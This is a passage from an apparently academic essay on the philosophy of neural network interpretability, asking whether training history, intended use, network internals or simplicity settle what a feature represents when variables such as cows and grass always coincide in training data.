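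Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from what a system has come to do reliably. Natural selection, learning with feedback, and a behaviour's contribution to an organism's survival can each stabilise that behaviour. The content of a representation then comes from the information that directly explains how the system performs the stabilised task. If the classifier's task is to identify cows, the feature represents cows, because its correlation with cows directly explains the classifier's success. Its correlation with grass explains that success only when combined with the fact that grass always came with cows.

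To apply Shea's account, we have to know the task. During training, "answer 'cow' when there is a cow" and "answer 'cow' when there is grass" described the same successful behaviour. Once we have chosen between these descriptions, we can use the account to work out what the feature represents, but we need a reason for the choice.

### Where the labels came from

The central objection to Millikan's and Shea's answers comes from the equal-gradient result. Training would have produced exactly the same network if the annotators had labelled grass, so it is unclear how the network's training history could determine which of the two variables the feature represents.

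The best reply uses a distinction from Elliott Sober, the philosopher who imagined the triangle machine. He illustrated it with a child's toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through holes of decreasing size. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of those balls, and no others, are green. There is selection *of* green balls, because they are the ones that reach the bottom, but there is selection *for* smallness, because only a ball's size affects whether it gets through.

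We can describe the labels in the same way. An annotator wrote "cow" under a photograph because it showed a cow. She would have written "no cow" under an empty meadow, though nobody showed her one. The cow therefore explains the label, and the label explains why the feature's firing lowered the loss. The grass only accompanied the cow, as green accompanied small size. On this reading, there was selection for the feature's agreement with cows, but only selection of a feature that also agreed with grass.

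If the annotators had labelled grass, the explanation would have involved grass instead. The computer would have received the same numbers for different reasons. The equal-gradient result is about the numbers, so it doesn't refute this reply.

Labels explain only part of what happened in training, because a photograph also affects training through the activation it produces. In our example, cows explain the label and grass explains the activation. Firing lowered the loss because the label and the activation agreed, so a full explanation has to mention both cows and grass. Sober's toy is simpler because colour plays no part at any stage.

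The origin of the labels and the sensitivity of the feature can therefore favour different contents.

| Annotators labelled | Feature responds to | Content by label origin | Content by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| cows | cow | cow | cow |
| cows | grass | cow | grass |
| grass | cow | grass | cow |
| grass | grass | grass | grass |

In the second row, firing on an empty meadow is a mistake if the label's origin determines what the feature represents, but correct if the feature's sensitivity does. The first and third rows can describe two networks with identical weights, but on the label-origin view their features represent different things.

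Historical theories can accept that last result, since they already allow exact duplicates to differ in content, as Davidson and Swampman do. But it means that an interpretability researcher can't discover the content by studying the network, however thoroughly. She would have to find out what the annotators were looking at. Hundertmark mentions a related complaint about historical theories, that they make content hard to know because the relevant history is unknown. That history is often easier to recover for a network than for a toad, since somebody may have kept the instructions to annotators.

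A more serious difficulty is that the label has the same origin for every feature that helps to produce the answer "cow". One feature may respond to horns, another to curved edges and another to brown fur. If what a feature represents depends only on why it lowered the loss, and cows explain that for all three, then all three represent cows. But it is more plausible that the edge detector represents edges, which later layers use to identify cows. We can then also say that the grass feature represents grass, which later layers use to identify cows. We can learn from the labels what the output should be about, but not what each step towards it is about.

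Annotators also make mistakes. Suppose they mistake cow-like boulders for cows in 20 of 10,000 photographs. "There is a cow" then agrees with the label on 9,980 photographs, and "the annotator thought there was a cow" agrees on all 10,000. On the 20 mislabeled photographs, the updates reward the network for agreeing with the annotator. A defender of the label-origin view can say that annotators were trying to identify cows, so cows still explain the labels in the normal case. But this makes the annotators' aims part of the explanation, and those aims affected the updates only through the labels.

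Artiga thinks that Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for can't solve the problem of indeterminate content. In his example of a dragonfly that catches mosquitoes, the mosquito's size, its food value and its lack of poison were all causally relevant to the dragonfly's success, so there was selection *for* catching something with each of these properties. The distinction excludes causally irrelevant properties, but it doesn't rank the relevant ones.

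### Does one variable explain the other?

Artiga starts with the set of properties that, on Millikan's account, explain the receiver's success. He proposes that a representation's content is the property that best explains why the others in the set tend to occur together.

For the dragonfly, the set is {mosquito, small, nutritious, flying}. Artiga lists the ordered pairs in which the first property helps to explain the second:

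(mosquito, small), (mosquito, nutritious), (mosquito, flying).

A mosquito's genes and development explain its size and wings, but being small doesn't explain having wings or being nutritious. Being a mosquito explains the other property in most of the pairs, so the neurons represent a mosquito. In the same way, honeybees that collect liquid to cool their nests represent water, because the substance is water, which explains why it is liquid and why it cools the nest when it evaporates. Artiga treats these explanatory relations as facts that don't depend on anyone's interests.

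Cows go where there is grass to eat, so grass helps to explain why a cow is in the photograph, but the cow doesn't explain the grass. If both variables are in the set, the only pair is therefore (grass, cow). The method then gives the surprising answer that the feature represents grass, even if annotators labelled cows and the feature responds only to cows.

There are two ways to avoid this. The first is to hold that only cows explain the receiver's success, as the label-origin argument suggests. Grass is then not in the set, and the feature represents cows, but Artiga's extra condition is not needed. The second is to change how the variables came to coincide. If an artist had made the training pictures by pasting cows onto lawns, neither variable would explain the other, and the feature would represent the two together. But the pasted pictures could match the originals pixel for pixel, and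 the network would then be the same. The feature's content would depend on how the pictures were made, even though this made no difference to how the feature formed or behaves.

Artiga accepts that some cases remain partly indefinite. Real dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers, and since being a mosquito doesn't explain being an aphid, he concludes that their neurons represent something like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper". He finds this reasonable because "bug" is a good approximation to it, but "cow or grass" has no such approximation. His examples also concern the properties of one insect or one substance, where a single underlying nature can explain why those properties occur together, whereas a cow and the grass beneath it are separate things.

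An earlier account by Manolo Martínez, which Artiga discusses, identifies the content with the whole cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. For the dragonfly, this cluster is roughly what makes something a mosquito. For cow and grass, the mechanism might be grazing, and the content might be something like "pasture with cattle". That describes the training photographs well, but it makes firing on a cow on a beach an error, even though the engineers wanted a cow detector. Artiga objects that Martínez's method can't exclude the patterns of light on the retina from the cluster, so the cluster may have no ordinary name.

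### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The classifier discussed so far has had only one training distribution. Many networks are first pretrained on a large and varied dataset and then go through *fine-tuning*, a shorter stage of training for a particular purpose. Variables that coincide in the fine-tuning data may have differed in many pretraining examples.

Suppose a network is first trained on photographs that include beaches with cows and meadows without them, and it develops one feature that responds to cows and another that responds to grass. Engineers then fine-tune it to say whether a photograph shows a cow, using only photographs of cows on grass and of streets without cows. If the grass feature has larger activations, the new output may depend mostly on it, just as the two-weight classifier relied on the variable with the larger scale. The grass feature would then help produce correct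 answers about cows, which raises the question of whether it still represents grass.

On an account like Neander's, the feature still represents grass, since grass activated it in both stages. On an account like Millikan's, what the feature represents depends partly on its receiver, and fine-tuning has given it a new one, the new output layer. That layer's success depended on cows, so the feature may have acquired a second content. Artiga's definition of function refers to selection in the recent past, which seems to favour the later stage. But if the engineers froze the earlier layers during fine-tuning, nothing in that stage could have changed the feature, and it is more natural to say that the feature kept its old content and the new output layer uses it badly.

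When fine-tuning updates every layer, the choice is less clear. The feature may change only slightly, or it may gradually start to respond to something else. The definition sets no number of updates after which pretraining stops counting. A theory that uses the whole history needs a way to weigh a long stage in which the variables differed against a short one in which they coincided.

The order of the stages affects what a network learns as well as what its features represent. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers first identify directions in a language model's activations that correspond to concepts they don't want it to rely on. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of each activation that lies along those directions, so the updates can't use it. This is meant to change how the model handles new kinds of input without changing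 the fine-tuning data. In our example, an engineer could remove the grass direction and leave the network to rely on the cow direction. The labels would fit both variables as well as before, but the network would learn a different rule.

Removing directions works only if the network already represents the variables separably when fine-tuning begins. Pretraining can therefore supply a distinction that the fine-tuning data lack. Success doesn't show that the directions represent exactly what the researchers said they do, because removing a direction can have the desired effect even if its label is slightly wrong.

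*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a related experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, while blocking either internal features related to mortality or the same number related to artefacts. Blocking the artefact features improved both measures of predictive performance, while blocking the mortality features made both worse. The number of blocked features can't explain the opposite results, so it mattered which features were available during fine-tuning. The improvement also suggests that artefacts predicted the right answer imperfectly, so this is evidence about variables that often coincide, and the case where they always coincide remains harder.

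### What did training select for in a language model?

For language models, the dispute is usually over whether a feature represents the world, the text about it, or the beliefs of the people who wrote or rated the text. A feature that is active on "the cow eats" and makes "grass" a likely next word might represent a fact about cows or a fact about which words tend to follow which.

Goldstein and Levinstein think pretraining can select for tracking the world. The loss rewards only predicting the next word, but a model may predict the words of a physics textbook better if it represents some physics. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. Probes could still read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and when researchers edited those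 activations, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more cautious about prediction alone. They propose that a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and selection favoured the state because it carried that information. Text can supply the information because people living in the world wrote it. They argue only tentatively that next-word prediction can satisfy the second condition, mainly in formal domains such as board games.

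Othello is a less decisive example than it seems, because the list of moves determines the position on the board. For any legal list, a claim about the board, "there is a black disc on this square", and a claim about the text, "this list of moves leads to a black disc on this square", are either both true or both false. Training therefore could not have rewarded tracking one without the other. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match in structure between activations and some part of the world isn't enough to settle what the activations represent. The system also has to exploit the match in a way that explains its success at a task. But Othello-GPT's task was to predict moves, and both descriptions explain its success at that.

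Ordinary text is sometimes false, and training still rewards the model for predicting it. For example, if a popular myth appears in the training data more often than its correction, training rewards the model for predicting the myth. This favours the view in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, that the features of a pretrained model represent *co-occurrence statistics*, meaning facts about which words appear together. Goldstein and Levinstein can reply that tracking the world still helps a model predict most text. But that is a claim about how a particular feature helps, and the pretraining objective alone can't establish it.

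Coelho Mollo and Millière base their argument mainly on fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune chatbots to be accurate, so whether an answer succeeds depends on the facts. States that help the model give true answers persist because they carry information about the relevant facts. On their view, such states can therefore refer to cows or rainstorms even if the model has never received an image.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes instead that fine-tuning redirects the features towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and annotations. Those beliefs coincide with the truth whenever the raters are right. If the raters are wrong about 20 of 1,000 answers, only those 20 cases separate truth from the raters' beliefs, and in each one the updates favour the false answer.

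This is the same problem as with the boulders mislabelled as cows. Coelho Mollo and Millière can point out that accuracy was the goal of fine-tuning, and that facts explain most of the raters' judgements. If that is enough, a rater's occasional error doesn't change what the feature represents, just as an occasional failed hunt doesn't change what the dragonfly's neurons represent. But the model is rewarded when its answer satisfies a mistaken rater, while the dragonfly gets no reward from a failed hunt. The analogy with natural selection therefore gives some support to the view that the feature represents the raters' beliefs.

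Cojocariu (2026) raises a different objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, arguing that a language model gets its connection to the world secondhand from human raters. A frog that snaps at the wrong thing goes hungry, but a language model's wrong answer is only judged by a person. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that people also depend on long causal chains, since most of us learned about quarks and ancient cities from other people. This is a good answer to the charge that the connection is indirect, but it doesn't help decide which point on the chain a feature represents, such as the fact or the rater's belief about it.

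The answer may be different when success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss recent models that control robots and learn from combinations of images, language and movement. They argue that some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot bring about a certain result. If the result is that the gripper holds a cup, the cup has to be there whatever any rater believes. But the cup may still coincide with a particular colour or position on the table throughout training.

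In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that language models are sources of mental content, but argues that their words are meaningful because they belong to an existing language. The word "cow" in a model's answer can mean *cow* because English speakers established that meaning. We can use that meaning to judge whether the answer is correct, but it gives us no standard for judging the features that produced the answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if those features do have contents, some may be "alien", tracking whatever helped during training and not matching human concepts.

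### Functions from intended use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes basing an AI system's functions on what people use it for rather than on its training history. It argues that networks are artefacts, so human intentions may determine their functions as they do for a fuel gauge. An AI system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text.

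*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that a part of a network has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to the system's intended use, even if engineers don't know what the part does and so can hardly have intended it. The paper gives the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but the paper argues that forming them was still the minerals' function, because that is how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. If the function of a part of a network is to carry information about something and it fails to do so, it misrepresents.

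This approach fits the reasons people study networks. Interpretability researchers usually want to know how a system might fail at its present task, whatever happened during its training. People can also have different intentions for networks with the same training data. One company may use a network to find cows, while another uses an identical copy to find pasture. If the answer for an empty meadow is "cow", the first company's copy has made a mistake, but the second's has correctly indicated pasture, even if the word is badly chosen.

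Users' intentions don't always cover the conflict inputs, though. A farmer who wants a camera to "spot the herd" may never have decided whether it should respond to an empty field. Two people can also use the same network for different purposes. If their intentions determined what the feature represents, it would have two contents at once, or its content would change whenever the user did. Hundertmark raises a similar problem for theories that drop history and rely on a creature's present dispositions. On those theories, a change in circumstances can too easily deprive a state of its content.

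Steve Petersen asked for a theory on which a state could be wrong by its own standard, but if we judge a state by its intended use, we apply somebody else's standard. That may be acceptable for an artefact, since we don't mind that a fuel gauge is wrong only by its builders' standard.

But even a clear intention does not settle what a feature in the middle of the network represents. Suppose the owner wants to find cows and uses the classifier only on farms where they always stand on grass. The feature could help by detecting cows, or by detecting grass, which the later layers then use to output "cow". Both are compatible with the owner's wish to find cows, so which description is right depends on what the feature responds to and how the later layers use it.

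## Can the network's own workings settle it?

What a feature responds to and how later layers use it depend on the trained weights, so both are fixed before the network receives any input on which the variables differ. Perhaps these facts determine what the feature represents, even if the training data and the engineers' intentions don't.

### An output for every possible input

A network has an output for every input it could receive, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, describe how this works in networks of ReLU neurons. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one simple formula in each:

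*f*(*x*) = *W*_i *x* + *b*_i for every input *x* in region *i*.

The outermost regions have no outer edge, so their formulas continue indefinitely.

Rocha and colleagues trained small networks to square numbers between −1 and 4. Suppose that for its largest inputs, such a network follows the straight line through the correct answers for 3 and 4, which are 9 and 16. The line rises by 7 each time the input increases by 1, so for an input of 10 the network outputs 16 + 6 × 7 = 58, although the square is 100. Training determined this output even though it included no examples near 10.

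The earlier layers compute a feature's activation, so training fixes the feature's response to an empty meadow in the same way.

But 58 is a mistake only if the network's task is to square numbers, and it is correct if the task is to continue the line. The weights determine the output, but we can't call it wrong without knowing the task.

### Why the responses alone leave no room for error

Suppose a researcher could list the feature's response to every possible input. If the feature represents whatever is common to all and only the inputs that activate it, it can never fire or stay silent by mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, because the feature's content includes every possible cause of its firing.

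The researcher could instead treat some of the responses as errors. Suppose the feature fires on cows on beaches and on empty meadows, as well as on cows on grass. Each of the four readings is consistent with this list if she counts the responses that don't fit that reading as errors.

| If the feature represents... | Responses that count as errors |
|---|---|
| cow | firing on an empty meadow |
| grass | firing on a cow on a beach |
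| both together | firing on either of these |
| either one | none |

If she chooses the reading with the fewest errors, she will end up with a description that fits every response and so leaves no errors, as with the horse and the horse-like cow. She needs a reason to exclude that description, and the list of responses doesn't contain one.

The network's workings also include how it computes the feature and what it uses the feature for. These could differ between two networks that respond identically to every input.

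### How the network computes the feature

We might judge whether a feature has made an error by looking at the earlier parts of the network that feed into it. If most of its input comes from neurons that respond to horns, hooves and hide, the feature seems to be combining evidence of a cow. If it then fires on a cowhide rug, we can say misleading evidence caused an error. If most of its input instead comes from neurons that respond to green areas and fine upright lines, "grass" is the more natural reading.

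This assumes that we know what the earlier neurons represent. In the training photographs, horns appeared only alongside grass, so calling a neuron a horn detector raises the same question as calling the feature a cow detector. We can trace the connections back to the pixels, but we find only patterns of colour and brightness there. The feature might represent one of those patterns, in which case firing on the rug may not be an error.

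A detector can also respond to one thing to track another. Coal miners used to take canaries underground and watch them for signs of poisonous gas, which affects a canary sooner than a person. Similarly, a feature could respond to an animal's horns and hide while later layers use it as a sign of pasture.

In language models, tracing these connections is harder because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that they train to copy the activations at one layer of the model. It first converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from the list:

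*z* = *σ*(*x W*_enc + *b*_enc)

copy of *x* = *z W*_dec + *b*_dec

Here *x* contains the model's activations, *z* is the long list, and *σ* is a function that sets most of the list to zero. Each position in *z* is a feature. Its encoder weights in *W*_enc determine which activations switch it on, and its decoder weights in *W*_dec determine what it adds to the copy.

Researchers usually name these features by giving another language model some texts that activate a feature and asking it for a description. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead compare the feature's weights with the model's own weights, which requires no texts. Comparing the encoder weights with the model's vector for each incoming token (a word or piece of a word) shows which tokens tend to switch the feature on. Comparing the decoder weights with the vectors that the model uses to choose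 its next token shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the tokens made more likely included "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

The inputs that activate a feature can be quite different from the outputs it makes more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the early layers had a coherent set of input tokens, but such features became very rare after the first third of the model. Features with a coherent set of output tokens were almost absent in the earliest layers but made up more than half of those in the last layer. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose partly by inspecting examples.

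To check the output side, they set individual features to zero and measured the change in the model's score for the token most closely associated with each one. They compared this with the effect of zeroing another feature that was active at the same point and had decoder weights of about the same size, but no coherent set of tokens. In 16 sets of tests on two models, the feature with coherent tokens had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for features with coherent tokens and 0.02 to 0.13 for those without. The weights therefore correctly predicted what a feature would do. But each test used the text that activated the feature most strongly, so the results don't show whether the prediction would hold after a distribution shift.

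A sparse autoencoder can hide a distinction that the network makes. One common training method penalises the sum of the feature strengths. Suppose the network has separate directions for cow and grass, at right angles to each other, and both are active with strength 1. If the autoencoder uses one feature for each, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature midway between them can produce the same activations with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. If cow and grass always occur together in the autoencoder's training data, the penalty favours merging them, provided that the decoder's directions all have the same length. Finding one autoencoder feature for both therefore doesn't show that the network itself has only one direction for them.

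### What the later layers do with the feature

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses a two-part test from Freiesleben. Under this test, part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. The second condition depends on the later layers.

Ronge and colleagues examined a feature in Llama 3.1 with the automatically generated label "references to coffee". It fired on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin". The model normally completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral with "coffin", but when the researchers suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket" instead. The word changed but the subject stayed the same, which suggests that the feature tracks the token "coff" rather than the concept of coffee.

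Another feature in the same model has a similar label but behaves differently. It fired on the English words "espresso" and "cappuccino" and on German and Japanese passages about coffee. Strengthening it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Both the inputs and the effects fit the subject of coffee rather than a string of letters.

These are a few selected examples, as Ronge and colleagues acknowledge, but they show how a feature's inputs and effects can together correct a label. They are also easier than the cow and grass case. Llama's training data presumably included both coffee and coffins, so the data already distinguished the two readings. The cow classifier's feature, however, passes both parts of the test for cow and for grass on every training photograph.

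Suppose a network predicts what will happen next in a video with sound, rather than producing only a label, and that cows and grass always appear together in its training videos. When the feature fires, the network predicts hooves, mooing and perhaps a farmer with a milk pail. These predictions seem to fit cows and not grass.

One commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* judges activations by the predictions they lead to. Under this test, firing on an empty meadow is a mistake if the network then predicts mooing that never comes. The commenter prefers this to explaining representation by what evolution or training optimised, because people can be right or wrong about whether something in the sky is a star or a comet even if the difference never affected their ancestors' survival. Swampman, who has no history, can also make mistakes under this test, since his predictions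 can fail too.

A failed prediction doesn't show which part of the network was wrong. In the training data, grass always appeared with hooves and mooing. A network could therefore represent grass correctly, learn that grass goes with mooing, and make the same predictions as a network whose feature represents cows. If the network predicts mooing in a meadow without cows, the mistake may be in the feature or in the later layers' inference from grass to mooing.

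More detailed predictions can make one reading more plausible. Suppose the feature's activation leads the network to predict that a particular shape will walk across the picture, hide the fence as it passes and turn its head at a noise. If the feature represents a cow, these predictions make sense. If it represents grass, the later layers must encode either detailed false generalisations about what grass does or the generalisation that grass always has a cow on it. The cow reading is simpler, but preferring it for that reason relies on a standard that isn't in the weights.

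*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes a biological case in which what cells represent depends largely on how the brain uses them. Rats' brains have "place cells", each most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places have strong connections. According to several models of how mammals plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find a short way to a goal. If so, the match between the connections and the layout of the environment helps explain how the rat reaches the goal, which is a reason to say that the cells represent places.

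The same paper warns that a match with one structure may be a by-product of a match with another that better explains the system's behaviour. A cow feature might have activations similar to those for horses and sheep because the network groups animals, or because it groups the fields they appear in. To decide, we would have to find out which similarities the later layers use and what they use them for.

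Some features also have a clear function inside a network but don't predict anything about the outside world. Language models use *attention*, a step in which the computation at one token draws information from earlier tokens. Liu and Deng identified features that make a token attend to a small set of others, and features that attract attention from many tokens. Removing a feature of the first kind had a median effect on attention 43 to 2,161 times as large as removing a comparison feature, depending on the test. For the second kind, the effect was 9 to 37 times as large. If a feature like this fires at the wrong moment, it may contribute to a bad prediction, but we can't determine from the prediction alone what the feature represented.

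### What the network would learn from its mistakes

Buckner proposes a standard of error that depends on how a learner corrects itself. Suppose a plastic decoy activates someone's "duck" state. She then expects quacking and feathers, based on past experience. When neither appears, she may learn to rely more on quacking and less on the features that decoys share with ducks. She can learn this by comparing her predictions with what she sees and hears, without anyone telling her that the object wasn't a duck.

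On this *forward-looking* theory, a state's content in a given environment is the property it would most likely come to track better there if properly working error correction changed it. The content doesn't depend on whether the correction ever happens. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo, she called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities couldn't show that her state represented only cats. But children usually learn the difference once they discover the mistake, so Buckner says that her state represented cats all along.

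The theory also applies to variables that usually coincide. Ravens hide food more quickly when another raven is watching. For years, researchers disagreed about whether such animals represent what a competitor *sees* or only the direction of its gaze. In most experiments, a bird that could see the food was also visibly looking at it.

In 2016, Buckner and two colleagues published an experiment that separated seeing from gaze cues. They first taught ravens to look through a peephole to find food that an experimenter had hidden. Each raven then hid food next to an open peephole while a recording of another raven played behind the wall. No competitor was visible, so there was no gaze to follow, but the ravens behaved much as they did when another bird was watching them through a window. Buckner concludes that they represented seeing even before they learned about peepholes. Some researchers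 remain unconvinced, and learning to use the peephole may have changed what the ravens represented rather than just revealing it.

A network with frozen weights can't correct itself in this way. Buckner says that frogs lack forward-looking content if they can't learn to stop snapping at pellets that look like flies. They may still have a simpler kind of content. Buckner doesn't discuss frozen networks, but a frozen cow classifier is in much the same position, because its feature will respond to an empty meadow in the same way no matter how many it has processed.

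Buckner's definition is about what would happen, but asking how the feature would change if engineers resumed training relies on a capacity for correction that the engineers would provide and the frozen network lacks. For a classifier, they would also have to provide labels, which would push the feature towards cows or grass depending on which they labelled. Buckner excludes this kind of training because the theory is supposed to explain how a system can be wrong without an outside judge.

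Language models fit the theory better during pretraining, when the next word in the text shows whether the prediction was right. But if content requires an ability to revise the state, a feature could have forward-looking content during pretraining and lose it when developers freeze the weights, even though its responses and effects stay the same. Buckner is willing to accept something like this. He thinks that if an agent can't improve even when it has strong evidence of its errors, we shouldn't attribute to its states any content beyond what it can already distinguish.

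A further difficulty is that if the network keeps learning, how the feature changes depends on the errors the network makes. Suppose the video network's feature fires whenever there is a cow or grass, and leads the network to predict both mooing and green ground. The network could then encounter several environments.

| New videos show... | Failed prediction | A likely correction | What the feature then tracks |
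|---|---|---|---|
| cows on beaches | green ground | stop predicting green ground | cow |
| empty meadows | mooing | stop predicting mooing | grass |
| only cows on grass | none | none | cow and grass equally |

The weights are the same at the start of each row, but the feature represents cow in the first environment and grass in the second. What it represents also depends on how the network learns. In the second environment, training could instead stop the feature from firing on empty meadows, so that it tracks cows. If the new videos contain both kinds of conflict input, training might split the feature into two. Buckner considers a similar split for a child whose concept lies midway between cat and tiger, but leaves the full treatment of such cases to future work.

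In the third row, where the environment matches the training data, no errors push the feature toward cow or grass. Buckner even expects learning to merge variables that always occur together, because a system with limited capacity can use one representation for everything that predicts the same outcomes. He cites the psychologist William James, who doubted that we would distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. Under the forward-looking theory, the network and its training distribution therefore aren't enough to settle whether the feature represents cow or grass. The answer also depends on which environment comes next.

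### Predicting a network's response before the shift

Whatever determines a feature's content, researchers may still be able to predict how a network will respond to conflict inputs by examining how it processes ordinary ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, in which a model may use gender directly or use profession as a proxy for it. Both explanations pass the paper's test of reproducibility, so researchers can decide between them only by their different predictions about new kinds of input.

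Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this kind of prediction on 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each network had to classify a string of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, two rules always gave the same answer:

- **Counting:** the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
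- **Nesting:** the numbers are equal, and no closing bracket comes before its partner.

For example, "(())" satisfies both rules, while "(()" satisfies neither. The conflict inputs were strings such as "())(", which satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule. The networks had one, two or three layers and differed in their random seeds and other training settings. All classified at least 99% of ordinary test strings correctly.

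On 1,000 conflict inputs, 66 of the networks always followed the counting rule, and about 10% followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18, all with a single layer, followed neither. They classified a string as valid if it began with an opening bracket, although this rule would have misclassified many training strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from an early stage of training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. A network's response to conflict inputs therefore may not follow any rule that fits its training data.

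They then looked for signs of the nesting rule in the networks' attention on ordinary strings. A transformer has several *attention heads*, each of which sets how much weight to give each earlier token. Some heads separated positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from positions where they hadn't. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on conflict inputs. But only 68% of the networks that mostly followed the rule had such a head, so the method missed the rest.

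The result also held for networks set aside for testing. The table gives AUROCs for predicting which networks followed the nesting rule.

| Information used for the prediction | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Li and colleagues could predict a network's rule better from its settings than from its internals if they had already seen other networks with the same settings. For new settings, only the internals helped much.

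They repeated the experiment with 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main verb's auxiliary. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" under either rule. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". An attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary in ordinary sentences predicted which networks would move it in sentences where the rules differ, with an AUROC of 0.76. These networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, so differences in training settings can't explain the result.

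Li and colleagues mention two related results. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that features that affect a model's behaviour on familiar inputs predict its errors on new ones better than features that don't. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) inspected a model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way it would fail, and supported their explanation with a visual illusion. Li and colleagues' own tests used simple tasks with known rules and many networks whose responses they could compare. Researchers studying one large model usually have neither known rules nor other networks to compare it with.

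Even a successful prediction doesn't show what the attention head represents or how the network uses it. Li and colleagues made all the heads in the relevant group of the question-forming networks attend equally to every earlier token, and the networks formed questions much as before. In the bracket networks, the same change altered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but often had large effects on conflict inputs.

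Those effects depended on how the heads behaved on the conflict inputs. Networks whose heads consistently focused on misplaced closing brackets followed the nesting rule less after the change. Networks whose heads focused on the other positions followed it more, so their attention had been working against the rule it predicted. A quarter of the heads that switched between the two patterns on ordinary strings settled on the misplaced brackets when given conflict inputs. The heads' attention on ordinary strings helped predict which rule a network would follow, but it didn't show whether the heads would push the network toward that rule or away from it.

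## Can simplicity or naturalness settle it?

Many readings of the cow and grass feature fit the training photographs but seem contrived, such as "cow until 2040, and grass from then on". Perhaps a feature represents the simplest or most natural of the variables that fit. That would at least exclude the contrived ones, provided we can say what makes a variable simple or natural. A puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman devised in the mid-twentieth century suggests that this is harder than it seems.

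### Green and grue

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as *grue* if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. A thing doesn't have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweller examined last year is grue, and so is a blue one that stays underground until after *t*.

Suppose every emerald anyone has examined so far was green. Then every one was also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first predicts that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue. We all expect it to be green, and the *new riddle of induction* is the problem of explaining why the evidence supports that expectation.

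The obvious reply is that "grue" is a contrived word whose definition mentions a date. Goodman answered it with another invented word. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need a date to define ours:

- **Green:** examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen.
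- **Blue:** examined before *t* and bleen, or not examined before *t* and grue.

These definitions have the same form as Goodman's, so green is as complex in their language as grue is in ours. We can't call green simpler without first choosing a language.

*Grue or The New Riddle of Induction* (Donnan, 2016) sets out a different reply, based on the work of the philosopher Frank Jackson. We should generalise a property from examined things to others only if the examined things would still have had it if nobody had examined them. The jeweller's emerald would still have been green, but not grue. This test seems to exclude grue, but it doesn't help us choose between cow and grass, because a photograph of a cow on grass would have shown both even if nobody had put it in the training set.

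### Plus and quus

In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke described a similar puzzle about meaning. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, someone who has never dealt with large numbers works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

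If the sceptic is right, she should have answered 5. Her earlier sums all used smaller numbers, so they fit both functions.

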